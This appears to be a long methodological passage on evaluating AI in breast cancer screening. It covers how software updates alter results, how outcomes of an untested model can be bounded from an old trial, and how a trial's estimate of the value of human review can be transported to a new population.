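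Version numbers are a less reliable guide, because the number can change when the algorithm does not. The German study in which AI acted as a third reader used Transpara 1.7.3, while MASAI used 1.7.0. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that, according to the manufacturer, both versions use the same algorithm. A site may also be unable to find the version number for an older trial. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* recommends stating the algorithm version and reports that journal editors often found such details missing.

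Manufacturers can also update software without a new trial. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that US and EU rules let them do so without new approval if they have described how they will collect data and retrain the model, and have set up monitoring of its quality in use. A year after adopting software because of a trial, a program may therefore be using a version the trial didn't test.

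### An update to the software from MASAI

Transpara 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the MASAI team published its interval cancer results for version 1.7. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 examinations from the Norwegian screening program. Two radiologists had read each examination without AI, and the researchers knew which women were diagnosed with cancer within two years.

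| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with the top score of 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening, with score 10 | 642 of 737 | 689 of 737 |
| Interval cancers, with score 10 | 90 of 200 | 89 of 200 |
| Cancers found at screening, with scores 1 to 7 | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers, with scores 1 to 7 | 61 | 67 |

Suppose a screening program plans to leave unread the examinations that the AI scores from 1 to 7, which make up about 68% of the total with either version. With version 1.7, radiologists found 32 cancers among these examinations, or one for every 2,500. With version 2.1, they found 10, or one for every 8,000. The update therefore removed more than two-thirds of the benefit of reading these examinations, even though the women and the radiologists were the same.

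The catch rate also fell, because the update mostly picked up cancers that radiologists could already see. The radiologists had found 34% of the 93 cancers that version 1.7 scored from 1 to 7, compared with 13% of the 77 that version 2.1 scored in that range. A site that combined the new version's sensitivity with the catch rate from a trial of the old version would overestimate what review adds. These figures come from small counts and a single make of machine, and some of the interval cancers were probably invisible at screening.

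The update raised 81 cancers to the top score but moved 35 out of it, including 24 interval cancers. Larsen and colleagues could not explain why some scores fell. A screening program that relied on the old version's flags would miss some cancers it used to find, even though the new version is better on average.

### Using an old trial to judge a new version

MASAI took nearly five years from its first participant to its interval cancer results, so nobody can repeat it for every update. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) worked out how much researchers can learn from an existing trial about a model it did not test. They consider trials that randomly assign groups of users, such as hospitals, to different models or to no model.

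Researchers can run a new model on the old trial's cases to see what output it would have given. The trial's outcomes are direct evidence about the new model only where a model in the trial gave the same output for similar cases. Models are usually deterministic, so a particular output may never have occurred for whole groups of patients in the trial.

The same output can still have a different effect, because people's response depends on how much they trust the model. A doctor may rush to a patient after an alert from a reliable system and ignore the same alert from one that is usually wrong. Chen and Oberst therefore let the outcome depend on four things:

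**Outcome = f(patient, model's output, model's performance, chance)**

Performance is a single number, such as accuracy or the false alarm rate. Three assumptions then make it possible to calculate lower and upper limits for the average outcome with the new model.

- Performance monotonicity means that, for a given patient and output, a better model never leads to a worse outcome.
- A neutral output, such as no alert, has the same effect whichever model produces it, and the same effect as having no model at all.
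- Bounded outcomes have a known worst and best value, such as 0 for death and 1 for survival.

| New model's output for a case | Who gave that output in the trial | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Any model, or the group without one | Observed average | Observed average |
| Alert | An equally good model | Observed average | Observed average |
| Alert | Only a worse model | Observed average | Best possible |
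| Alert | Only a better model | Worst possible | Observed average |
| Either | Nobody | Worst possible | Best possible |

If both better and worse models gave the alert, the average outcome under the better models is the upper limit and the average under the worse models is the lower limit. Averaging each limit over all cases gives the limits for the new model. Chen and Oberst prove that narrowing these limits requires further assumptions.

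### Why a higher threshold is easier to evaluate

Chen and Oberst illustrate the method with a system that alerts staff when a patient's risk score exceeds a threshold. In the trial, one group of hospitals has the system and the other has no alerts. Suppose the system alerts staff to 100 of every 1,000 patients, and 80 of those 100 survive.

A hospital now wants a higher threshold that would produce only 60 alerts per 1,000 patients, with a smaller share of false ones. The trial shows what happens to patients like the other 940, who would get no alert, because some of its hospitals didn't have the system. The 60 patients who would still get an alert also got one in the trial. If 48 of them survived, at least 48 should survive with a more trustworthy system. At most, all 60 would survive, so the lower and upper limits differ by 12 per 1,000 patients. The lower limit, which matters most for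 safety, comes from the trial data.

The effect of lowering the threshold to produce 150 alerts is much harder to judge. Fifty of those patients never got an alert in any hospital, so anywhere from 0 to 50 of them could survive. The original 100 would now get alerts from a system with more false alarms, which staff may trust less. The trial therefore gives only an upper limit of 80 survivors among them, and the lower limit is zero. For all 150 patients, the limits are 130 per 1,000 apart, and they would still be 50 apart if trust stayed the same.

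The direction reverses in a trial that compares reading every case with leaving AI-cleared cases unread. Raising the threshold would leave more cases unread, including some that people read in both groups of the trial. Lowering it would send more cases to readers, and the group in which people read everything shows roughly what they would find. The trial therefore gives the least support for cutting review further than it did.

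Trust matters less in an automated-only arm, where the same decision should lead to the same outcome whichever version of the algorithm made it. Results from that arm are therefore easier to carry over to a new version than results from the arm with reviewers.

Chen and Oberst also warn against adopting an update just because it is more accurate. In their simulation, a model with 62.5% accuracy led to 48% survival, and one with 47.5% accuracy led to 71%. The more accurate model alerted staff to the sickest patients, whom they were already watching. The Transpara update was similar in that it flagged more of the cancers that two radiologists had found but no more of those they had missed. The update could still be useful to a program that has dropped its second reader, because for 23 of the 58 screen-detected cancers that moved up to the top score, only one of the two radiologists had seen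 anything suspicious.

### Using the correct answers to narrow the limits

A weakness of performance monotonicity is that people who trust a model more will also follow it more often when it is wrong, so a better model could make some outcomes worse. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (July 2026), Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, including Chen and Oberst, replace it with a more careful version. They assume that better performance on a type of case never worsens the outcome when the model's output is correct and never improves it when the output is wrong.

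They also assume that a correct output never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, which they call counterfactual correctness. This helps to limit the possible outcomes of outputs that never occurred in the trial. Suppose a new model flags a patient whom every model in the trial cleared. If the patient was sick, the new flag is correct, so the outcome should be at least as good as the one in the trial. If the patient was healthy, the flag is wrong, so the outcome should be no better than the one in the trial. In both cases the trial data provide one limit on the outcome, whereas Chen and Oberst's method has to set both limits at the extremes.

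Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on the trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County. In the simulated trial, a system alerted the judge to 28% of defendants. With a lower threshold, it would have alerted the judge to 80%. For that threshold, on an outcome scale from 0 to 1, the limits were 0.70 apart with the earlier method and 0.33 with the new one. For a retrained model with the original threshold, the new method narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.12. The true value was inside the limits each time, but the simulated judge and defendants behaved largely as the assumptions require.

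A gap of 0.33 is still too wide for most decisions. The method also requires the correct answer for every case in the trial. Cancer registries can come close to supplying this, but court and insurer records cannot. In the simulation, Zhang and colleagues treated the answer as known for everyone. In a related test, they hid it for defendants who had to post bail, and the gap grew from 0.14 to 0.20.

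Counterfactual correctness may also fail in screening, depending on the outcome measured. A flag that leads to the diagnosis of a harmless cancer is correct, but the treatment that follows may leave the woman worse off. This problem does not arise if the outcome is whether the program found the cancer.

### Reusing the cases on which both models agree

Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, recommend running a new trial but making it smaller. In their main design, an AI model picks out high-risk patients, and researchers randomly assign those patients to extra care or standard care. When a new model replaces the old one, its high-risk patients fall into two groups. The old model would also have picked some of them, and the earlier trial already has data on patients like these. Researchers then need to recruit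 mainly the patients whom only the new model picks. If s is the share of the new model's high-risk patients whom the old model also picks:

**Effect with new model = s × (effect in patients both models pick) + (1 − s) × (effect in patients only the new model picks)**

Researchers compared a cancer-risk model called Mirai with an earlier model from the same developers on 130,712 mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco. The older model's riskiest 5% of examinations included 46.6% of Mirai's riskiest 5%. A trial of extra MRI scans for Mirai's high-risk group would need 20,392 women. Reusing data from a completed trial of the older model would reduce that number by 9,503 and save about $2.9 million in scans. The overlap was only 2.5% with a model trained to rate breast density instead of cancer risk, so almost no data from a trial of that model could be reused.

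Nercessian and colleagues get an estimate instead of a pair of limits, but they need stronger assumptions. Patients with the same output must have the same expected outcome whichever model produced it, so trust in the model must not affect outcomes. The patients, the outcome definitions and the care that follows a flag must also match between the trials. The team notes that this could fail if doctors have started to offer more high-risk women a drug that prevents breast cancer, because fewer of them would develop the disease than in the old trial. New scanners like those in London could also make old data unrepresentative.

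They also assume that clinicians comply with the model. That cannot hold in a trial of human review, where reviewers are there to overrule the algorithm when it is wrong, but it holds automatically in an automated-only arm. A study of human review could therefore reuse old automated-only cases with some confidence, but would need new evidence on how reviewers treat the updated algorithm.

| | Chen and Oberst | Zhang and colleagues | Nercessian and colleagues |
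|---|---|---|---|
| Same output from a better model | Never worse | Never worse if correct, never better if wrong | Same outcome |
| Output never seen in the trial | Worst and best possible values | One limit often comes from data | Recruit new patients |
| Extra information needed | A performance figure for each model | The correct answer for every case | A new, smaller trial |
| Evidence against the assumptions | Worse outcomes with the better model where both give the same alert | Better outcomes with the model that was wrong where the two disagree | Different patients, care or rates of overruling in the two trials |

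Most of the tests in the first two columns require a trial with at least two models. One exception is the test of the neutral output, which needs only one model and a comparison group without one. The absence of an alert is not neutral if patients without an alert do better or worse in hospitals that have the system than similar patients in hospitals that don't. For instance, staff may be taking the lack of an alert as reassurance.

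None of these tests can prove an assumption true. They compare averages, so harm to some patients can cancel out benefit to others, and a future model may differ from every model in the trial. Passing a test in a small trial is even weaker evidence, because the test would have detected only a large violation.

### Limits for rare outcomes

In cancer screening, even a few unfamiliar outputs can make the limits too wide to be useful. Suppose an update gives 3% of women an output that no similar woman received in the trial. Without further knowledge, anywhere from none to all of these women could have an interval cancer, so the limits are 30 per 1,000 apart. That gap is more than 100 times the difference between the two groups in MASAI, which was about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000, and chance adds further uncertainty.

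Outside data can provide a realistic figure to replace the extreme case in which all 30 women have cancer. In Larsen and colleagues' data for version 1.7, 80 of the 13,334 women with a score of 9 had cancer, including 35 with interval cancers. Of the 11,963 women with a score of 10, 732 had cancer, including 90 with interval cancers. The table applies these rates to the 30 women, with a lower limit of zero throughout.

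| Assumption about the 30 women | Gap per 1,000 if they resemble score 9 | Gap per 1,000 if they resemble score 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers miss every cancer among them | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Readers miss no more than two Norwegian radiologists did | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Knowing how common cancer is narrows the limits far more than any of the statistical refinements. Even so, only the smallest of these gaps is well below the difference in MASAI, and obtaining it requires assuming how well readers perform, which a trial of review is meant to measure. The rates would also have to hold at the new site.

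The most useful number to get first is the share of cases whose output changes. The MASAI team could count these cases for any new version, using the trial's stored images. A screening program can do the same by silently running both versions on its own recent cases, then having people read the ones on which the versions disagree. If only 0.1% of outputs change instead of 3%, the widest limits shrink from 30 per 1,000 to 1 per 1,000.

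### Testing several versions at once

Chen and Oberst recommend trials that include several models whose outputs differ and whose performance varies within a reasonable range. The updated model's output then matches that of at least one trial model in more cases, and researchers can test the assumptions about trust. An absurd model, such as one that always raises an alert, would cover every possible alert but would not help, because staff would soon ignore it.

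The drawback is that such a trial needs more participants. Suppose the Lund team had split MASAI's AI group equally between two versions and found the same interval cancer rate with both. The upper end of each version's confidence interval would have been about 1.27 instead of 1.18, above the margin of 1.20, so neither version would have passed. Researchers could recover some of the lost precision by pooling data from the women for whom both versions gave the same output, if they assumed that radiologists trusted the two versions similarly.

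*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a more flexible option, the adaptive platform trial. Researchers add new versions as additional groups under a single protocol and drop old ones when they are no longer relevant. This design suits outcomes that are known quickly, such as the laboratory result for a polyp. Interval cancers take two years or more to appear, so a version could be gone from both the trial and the market before anyone knew how many cancers it had missed.

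## How can a trial's estimate be recalculated for a new population?

Suppose a breast screening trial finds that human review, compared with an automated-only arm, prevents 0.6 missed cancers per 1,000 first screens and 0.1 per 1,000 repeat screens. First screens make up 17% of the trial, so the average benefit is 0.17 × 0.6 + 0.83 × 0.1, or about 0.19 per 1,000. In a newer program that wants to use the result, half of the screens are first screens. If review helps as much there for each type of screen, the average benefit is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.35 per 1,000. The benefit nearly doubles because first screens are more common, even though the software and the reviewers' skill are the same.

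Demographers have used this calculation, called standardization, for more than a century. It keeps the trial's result for each type of case and replaces the trial's mix of cases with the target site's:

**Value at the target = sum over all types of case of (share of the target's cases) × (value of review for that type in the trial)**

The calculation has to include a feature only if it is an effect modifier, meaning that it changes the value of review, and is more common in one place than the other. The arithmetic is easy, but knowing whether the result for each type of case carries over to the new population is much harder.

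### When is the calculation valid?

*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) sets out the conditions that most methods share. Let Y be the outcome of a case, such as a missed cancer. Each case has two possible outcomes, Y¹ if a person reviews it and Y⁰ if the algorithm decides alone, but we see only one of them. E[…] means an average, the vertical bar means "among", and x stands for the recorded features of a case. Four conditions are then enough to recalculate the trial's estimate for a new population.

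- The trial is sound. Cases assigned to each arm represent all the trial's cases with the same features: E[Yᵃ | x, trial, assigned to a] = E[Yᵃ | x, trial], where a is 1 for review and 0 for no review.
- "Review" and "algorithm" mean the same thing in both places. Whenever a case gets a, its outcome is Yᵃ, whether it is in the trial or at the target.
- Researchers have measured every effect modifier that differs. Among cases with the same features, review is worth the same in both places: E[Y⁰ − Y¹ | x, target] = E[Y⁰ − Y¹ | x, trial].
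- The trial includes every kind of case that the target has: Pr(trial | x) > 0 for every x that occurs at the target.

Randomization satisfies the first condition, apart from chance and dropouts, but doesn't help with the other three. A site can check the fourth by comparing its own cases with the trial's. It can check the third only with outcomes from its own automated-only arm, and a site with such an arm would have little need for the calculation.

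Degtiar and Rose also point out that trials and target sites can differ in their subjects, setting, treatment and outcome measures. Most of the methods adjust only for the subjects and assume that everything else is the same, which is a strong assumption for human review.

Even a measured feature may be hard to use if two places record it differently. *Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025) applied the results of a breast cancer drug trial to patients in a national registry. Results for HER2, a protein that affects treatment, were missing for 53% of the trial's patients and 10% of the registry's. The researchers had to merge "negative" and "unknown" into one category, so that category contained different kinds of patients in the two datasets. Breast density, which radiologists often judge by eye, could cause the same problem in screening.

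### Which differences matter?

Two sites differ in many ways, but most of the differences are harmless. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, sort the differences with a selection diagram. The researcher draws a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then adds a square pointing to every variable that may be produced differently at the two sites. If a variable has no square, the researcher is assuming that the same process produces it at both sites.

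In the screening example, arrows run from "type of screen" and "review" to "missed cancer". A square points to "type of screen" because the newer program has more first screens. If that is the only square, the difference between the programs affects missed cancers only through the type of screen, and reweighting by type of screen is enough. A square pointing directly to "missed cancer" would mean that similar women have different outcomes in the two places for reasons not shown in the diagram, such as less careful reviewers, and reweighting by type of screen would not correct for that.

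Some differences between the trial and the target site need no adjustment. For example, the site may currently review only its most suspicious cases, while the trial chose cases for review at random. Pearl and Bareinboim show that a difference in who receives a treatment does not prevent transport, because random assignment in the trial removes its influence.

Reweighting is riskier when the recorded feature is only a proxy for the one that changes the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York. The effect depends on age, but the trial recorded only language skill, which tends to improve with age. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire language skills at a younger age, the trial's average effect already applies to New York, and reweighting by language skill would introduce an error.

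The type of screen could mislead in a similar way. Suppose first screens benefit more from review only because the reader has no earlier images for comparison. In the trial, every woman at a repeat screen has earlier images. The target program lost the earlier images for a fifth of its repeat screens in a computer migration, so 60% of its screens lack them, although only 50% are first screens. The true benefit is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.40 per 1,000, but reweighting by type of screen gives 0.35. The site would get the right answer if it recorded whether earlier images were available and reweighted by that instead.

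Adjusting for something that happens after review, such as recall, needs particular care. Suppose reviewers in the trial recalled 20 women per 1,000 and 5 of them had cancer, while reviewers at the target recall 40. Applying the trial's 25% yield to those 40 recalls would predict 10 cancers per 1,000, but recalling more women does not create more cancer. Pearl and Bareinboim give a separate formula for features that arise after treatment, but it fails if something unmeasured affects both the feature and the outcome. It would not help in this example, because how suspicious a tumor looks affects both recall and diagnosis.

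A selection diagram's accuracy depends on the knowledge used to draw it. Pearl and Bareinboim stress that two diagrams can fit the same data perfectly and still require different calculations. Radiologists and program managers therefore have to say where the sites differ, because a statistician cannot determine this from the data alone.

### Three ways to do the calculation

Researchers can recalculate the estimate by hand if they only need to account for two types of screen. Once they add age, breast density, family history and make of machine, they need a statistical model because many combinations contain few cases or none.

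One option is to model the outcomes. Researchers use the trial's data to predict a woman's chance of a missed cancer from her features, with and without review. They make both predictions for every woman at the target site and average the differences. In the example, the model predicts a benefit of 0.6 per 1,000 for first screens and 0.1 per 1,000 for repeat screens, which gives an average of 0.35 per 1,000 across the women at the target site.

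Researchers can also reweight the trial's cases so that they resemble the target's. Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2017) derive the weights in *Transportability of Trial Results Using Inverse Odds of Sampling Weights*. If researchers combine the records of 200,000 women in the trial with those of 200,000 women at the target, each trial woman's weight is the odds that a woman in the combined records with her features comes from the target.

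| | Women in trial | Women at target | Weight | Trial women after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screens | 34,000 | 100,000 | 2.9 | 100,000 |
| Repeat screens | 166,000 | 100,000 | 0.6 | 100,000 |

Each first screen in the trial now counts as about 2.9 screens and each repeat screen as 0.6. Comparing the weighted arms gives 0.35 again. (If the two lists had different lengths, every weight would change by the same factor, which cancels out.)

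Webster-Clark and colleagues warn that weighting can enlarge a chance imbalance between the arms. Suppose 18% of the review arm and 16% of the automated-only arm are first screens. After weighting, the shares are about 52% and 48%, and the gap grows from 2 points to about 3.5. Calculating the weights separately for each arm avoids this.

The new estimate is also less certain, so a trial that was just large enough for its own population may be far too small for the target population. Suppose the trial has 100,000 women in each arm, and the algorithm alone misses 2.0 cancers per 1,000 first screens and 0.5 per 1,000 repeat screens. The standard error is then about 0.12 per 1,000 for the trial's own average and about 0.23 for the target. The target's is larger because half of its estimate depends on the 17% of women in the trial who were at their first screen.

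The third option, a doubly robust estimator, combines the other two. It takes the outcome model's average prediction for the target and corrects it by adding the weighted average of the model's errors on the trial's cases. The table shows what happens in the example when researchers leave the type of screen out of one part or both.

| Where researchers leave out type of screen | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
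|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 |
| Outcome model only | 0.185 | +0.165 | 0.350 |
| Weights only | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 |
| Both | 0.185 | 0 | 0.185 |

In the second row, the model predicts 0.185 for everyone, which is 0.415 too low for first screens and 0.085 too high for repeat screens. With correct weights, each type makes up half of the weighted trial, so the predictions are 0.165 too low on average. Adding 0.165 to 0.185 gives the correct estimate, 0.35. When both the model and the weights are wrong, the estimate is the trial's original average.

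*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) compares all three approaches on a trial of heart surgery and finds that they give similar results. This agreement makes a modeling mistake less likely, but it is not evidence that researchers measured the right features, because all three approaches used the same ones.

### Has anyone done this for a trial of human review?

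*When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* (Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 applications of these methods published up to December 2024. Its tables include trials of blood pressure drugs, cancer treatments and housing vouchers, but none of AI or of human review. Only 20 of the 64 set out to answer a practical question; the rest mainly developed methods. Of those 20, 12 used inverse odds weights, and 12 reported no specific method for choosing which features to adjust for, although the result depends on that choice.

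Lung cancer screening is a close parallel. The National Lung Screening Trial compared low-dose CT scans with chest X-rays at 33 American centers, but its participants were healthier and better educated than most Americans who qualify for screening. *Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population* (Robertson, Joyce and colleagues, 2024) reweighted 51,274 of them to resemble 685 respondents to a national survey, who represented 5.7 million adults.

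| | Trial | National population |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 60 | 63 |
| Has diabetes | 9.7% | 20.6% |
| Has a bachelor's degree or more | 31.9% | 15.0% |
| Lung cancer deaths with X-ray, per 100,000 person-years | 312 | 386 |
| Deaths prevented by CT (95% confidence interval) | 67 (27 to 106) | 71 (4 to 138) |
| Ratio of death rates, CT to X-ray (95% confidence interval) | 0.79 (0.68 to 0.91) | 0.82 (0.67 to 0.99) |

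The estimates hardly changed, but the confidence interval for deaths prevented widened by about 70%, and its lower end is now close to zero. A policymaker who looked only at the trial would therefore be too confident about the national benefit.

Reweighting did not account for every difference between the trial and ordinary practice. About 90% of the trial's participants attended their screens, a higher rate than in ordinary practice, so Robertson and colleagues say their figures may be a best case. They could not estimate the benefit for people under 55 or for lighter smokers, whom American guidelines now include, because the trial had not enrolled any. A screening program that tried to recalculate a human-review trial's estimate for its own population would face similar gaps, as well as differences between its reviewers and the trial's.

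### What if nobody recorded an important feature?

Suppose review helps most when a woman has dense breasts, which make tumors harder to see, but the trial did not record density. Suppose also that half the women in the trial had dense breasts. At first screens, review prevented 1.0 missed cancer per 1,000 women with dense breasts and 0.2 per 1,000 others, which gives the observed average of 0.6. At repeat screens, the figures were 0.15 and 0.05, for an average of 0.1.

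If only a quarter of the target's women have dense breasts, the benefit is 0.4 per 1,000 first screens and 0.075 per 1,000 repeat screens. The target's true average is 0.24, compared with the transported estimate of 0.35. A short formula gives the size of the error:

**Error = (extra benefit for cases with the feature) × (share with the feature in the trial − share at the target)**

Averaged over the target's equal mix of screens, women with dense breasts gain an extra 0.45 per 1,000, so a gap of 25 percentage points in the share of women with dense breasts produces an error of 0.45 × 0.25, or 0.11 per 1,000. For an unrecorded feature, nobody knows the extra benefit or the gap, but a site can calculate how large they would have to be to change its decision. If the site would keep review for a benefit of at least 0.2 per 1,000, the error would have to reach 0.15. With an extra benefit of 0.45,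 the gap would have to be 33 percentage points, meaning that fewer than 17% of the target's women had dense breasts. Radiologists at the site could probably say immediately whether that is realistic.

Often nobody can name the missing feature. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions* (2019) describes a method that doesn't need a name. Researchers compare women who look alike on every recorded feature and guess how many more cancers per 1,000 the target would miss than the trial did, once without review (d₀) and once with it (d₁). The corrected estimate is:

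**Value at the target = 0.35 + d₀ − d₁**

If the target's cancers are harder for everyone to see, d₀ and d₁ might both be 0.3, and the estimate stays at 0.35. If its reviewers are also weaker than the trial's, d₁ might be 0.5, and the estimate drops to 0.15. In the lung trial, Robertson and colleagues likewise found that even a strong hidden difference between the trial and the country barely changed the ratio of death rates, as long as it affected CT and X-ray screening similarly. To reverse their conclusion, a difference would have to be moderately strong and affect the two unequally.

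The example in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions* uses a hepatitis trial with ten centers and bases the range of guesses on how far average outcomes varied between those centers. A trial at a single center, like MASAI, cannot supply such a range.

### Do differences or ratios travel better?

So far, the calculation has applied the trial's differences to the new population, such as 0.6 fewer missed cancers per 1,000 first screens. It could apply ratios instead. In the hypothetical trial, the number of cancers missed with review is 70% of the number missed without it at first screens, and 80% at repeat screens.

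| Missed cancers per 1,000 in the trial | Without review | With review | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screens | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Repeat screens | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 |

The choice between carrying over the trial's ratios and carrying over its differences can matter as much as the mix of cases. Suppose cancer is twice as common in the target population as in the trial for both types of screen, so the algorithm alone would miss 4.0 cancers per 1,000 first screens and 1.0 per 1,000 repeat screens. If the ratios carry over, review prevents 1.2 missed cancers per 1,000 first screens and 0.2 per 1,000 repeat screens, for an average of 0.70. If the differences carry over, the average is still 0.35.

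In this case the ratio is right, and the formula for review value shows why. Without review, the share of all cases that are missed cancers is p(1 − Se). With review, it is p[(1 − Se)(1 − c) + Se·w]. Dividing the second by the first gives:

**Ratio = (1 − c) + w × Se/(1 − Se)**

Prevalence has disappeared, so if only prevalence differs between the sites, the ratio stays the same and the difference grows in proportion to p.

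A longer gap between screens has the opposite effect. Suppose the outcome is interval cancers, and women in the target population wait an extra year between screens. In that year, one more cancer per 1,000 women appears that was too small for anyone to see at the screen. For first screens, the rates per 1,000 are now 3.0 without review and 2.4 with it. Review still prevents 0.6 cancers per 1,000, but the ratio has risen from 0.70 to 0.80. Carrying over the old ratio would give a prediction of 0.9 prevented.

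Neither the difference nor the ratio can be applied unchanged to a new population in which the algorithm misses a different share of cancers. In the earlier example where a harder mix of cancers lowered the algorithm's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the difference rose from 0.19 to 0.50 and the ratio fell from 0.68 to 0.58.

Many epidemiologists believe that ratios generally carry over to new populations better than differences do. Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson (2022), in *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions*, found no logical reason why they should. They also proved that the ratio and the difference can almost never both carry over. For one type of case, let m be the rate of missed cancers without review in the trial and n the rate at the target. If review multiplies the rate by the same ratio r in both places, it lowers the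 rate by m(1 − r) in the trial and n(1 − r) at the target. These are equal only if r = 1, so that review has no effect, or if m = n, so that similar cases have the same outcomes in both places without review.

A team therefore has to choose a scale, and can base the choice on why the error rates differ. A higher rate caused by more disease is a reason to use the ratio, while one caused by more cancers that no reviewer could have seen is a reason to use the difference. If the cause is unclear, the team can calculate the estimate on both scales and treat the gap between the results as part of the uncertainty.

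Many medical papers report odds ratios. Transporting these may require adjustment even for features that don't modify the effect, as Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*. The average odds ratio can change with the mix of cases even when the odds ratio for each type of case stays the same. Differences in rates and ratios of rates don't have this problem.

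### A site that already reviews every case

Most sites that are considering removing human review still have it, so they know, or can find out, how many errors they make when people review every case. Only the outcomes without review need to be transported from the trial. Dahabreh and colleagues derived a formula for this situation, in which everyone in the target population gets the same one of the trial's two treatments. Applied to review, the formula multiplies the site's own error rate for each type of case by the trial's ratio of errors without review to errors with it, then averages the results over the site's cases.

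Suppose the newer program, with its equal mix of first and repeat screens, misses 2.1 cancers per 1,000 first screens and 0.6 per 1,000 repeat screens with review, or 1.35 on average. In the trial, removing review multiplied missed cancers by 2.0/1.4 at first screens and by 0.5/0.4 at repeat screens. If the same ratios apply, the newer program's predicted rates without review are 3.0 and 0.75, or 1.88 on average. The table compares this prediction with those from two other assumptions.

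| What carries over from the trial, for each type of screen | Missed without review | Missed with review, observed | Prevented by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1.88 | 1.35 | 0.53 |
| Difference | 1.70 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Algorithm's own rate of missed cancers | 1.25 | 1.35 | −0.10 |

The calculation in the last row has the great advantage of not depending on the trial's reviewers. The site's own results already reflect how good its reviewers are, and the trial supplies only the results without review. But the calculation subtracts the site's figure from the trial's, so it counts any difference in how common cancer is between the two populations as an effect of review. Here, review appears to cause missed cancers, probably because the women in this program have more cancer than those in the trial. Comparing the program's total number of cancers, found and missed, with the trial's would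 help to test that explanation.

If the site's rates with review had matched the trial's, at 1.4 and 0.4, all three rows would give 0.35. A site can therefore learn a good deal by comparing its own reviewed outcomes with those in the trial's review arm before it transports the estimate. Silent running can then replace some assumptions with data, because the site learns how the algorithm scored the women whom doctors later diagnosed with cancer.

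The site must also use the kind of review that the trial tested. Two radiologists reading without AI match MASAI's control group, but not a trial arm in which one radiologist sees the software's marks. If the site reviews only some of its cases, as most fraud teams do, the reviewed cases are a biased sample. Dahabreh and colleagues extend their method to such sites, but the site must have recorded everything that influenced both the choice of cases and their outcomes. This is hard to do when investigators choose claims partly on hunches, which they are unlikely to record.

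### What reweighting cannot supply

All of these methods give more weight to some of the trial's cases and less to others, so they can't produce a decision that nobody made in the trial. For example, the people arrested in Dane County, Wisconsin, could be reweighted to match those arrested in Utah on age, charge and criminal history. Almost every decision in the reweighted data would still come from one judge, who was far more lenient than Utah's, so the result would describe how defendants like Utah's would be treated in Dane County.

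Researchers could treat a reviewer's experience as another feature to match. But if only 2 of a trial's 16 radiologists are new to the job, and every radiologist at the target site is, the weighted estimate would depend entirely on those two people. Workflows have the same limit, since a trial without arbitration contains no panel decisions to reweight. A new version of the algorithm may also give outputs that never occurred in the trial, in which case the old data may provide bounds at most.

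Outcome models can hide such gaps. If a program also screens women of 35, an analyst trying to reweight MASAI's participants would see that none were that young. An outcome model would still produce an estimate for these women by extrapolating from older ones. It is safer to calculate the result only for the women whom the trial covers and to report separately what share of the program they represent.

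Access to data is a more ordinary obstacle. The standard methods need individual records from the trial and at least the features of the target's cases, and privacy rules often prevent anyone from combining the two. Adamson and colleagues describe a workaround, entropy balancing, that needs only summary figures from the target. The trial's team weights its records so that, for example, the average age and the share of first screens match the target's. A published table of results by type of screen would be enough for a simple adjustment like the one that opened this section.

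Adamson and colleagues advise against transport when important modifiers are missing or the health systems differ too much. Collecting new data at the target may then be the only sound option. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework, is similarly cautious about single trials. It asks researchers to state the population, task, organization and AI system to which they expect a result to apply, and what further evidence would support applying it more widely.

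### Combining several trials for one target

With more than one trial, the usual approach is a meta-analysis, which averages the results and gives more weight to precise trials. These weights don't take into account how closely each trial resembles the target population. Suppose the benefit of review is 0.6 per 1,000 first screens and 0.1 per 1,000 repeat screens everywhere. A large trial with 10% first screens finds an average benefit of 0.15 per 1,000, and a small one with 60% finds 0.40. If the large trial gets 80% of the weight, the pooled estimate is 0.20. That is correct for a program with 20% first screens, a mix that matches neither trial and may not match any real program.

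*Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example involving a class of blood pressure drugs for kidney disease. A meta-analysis of 11 trials found a benefit, which was larger for patients with a lot of protein in their urine. Only 6% of the participants were African American, and 7 of the trials had none. The pooled estimate is a poor guide to the benefit for African American patients because they differ from other patients in the usual cause of the disease and in how often they have protein in their urine.

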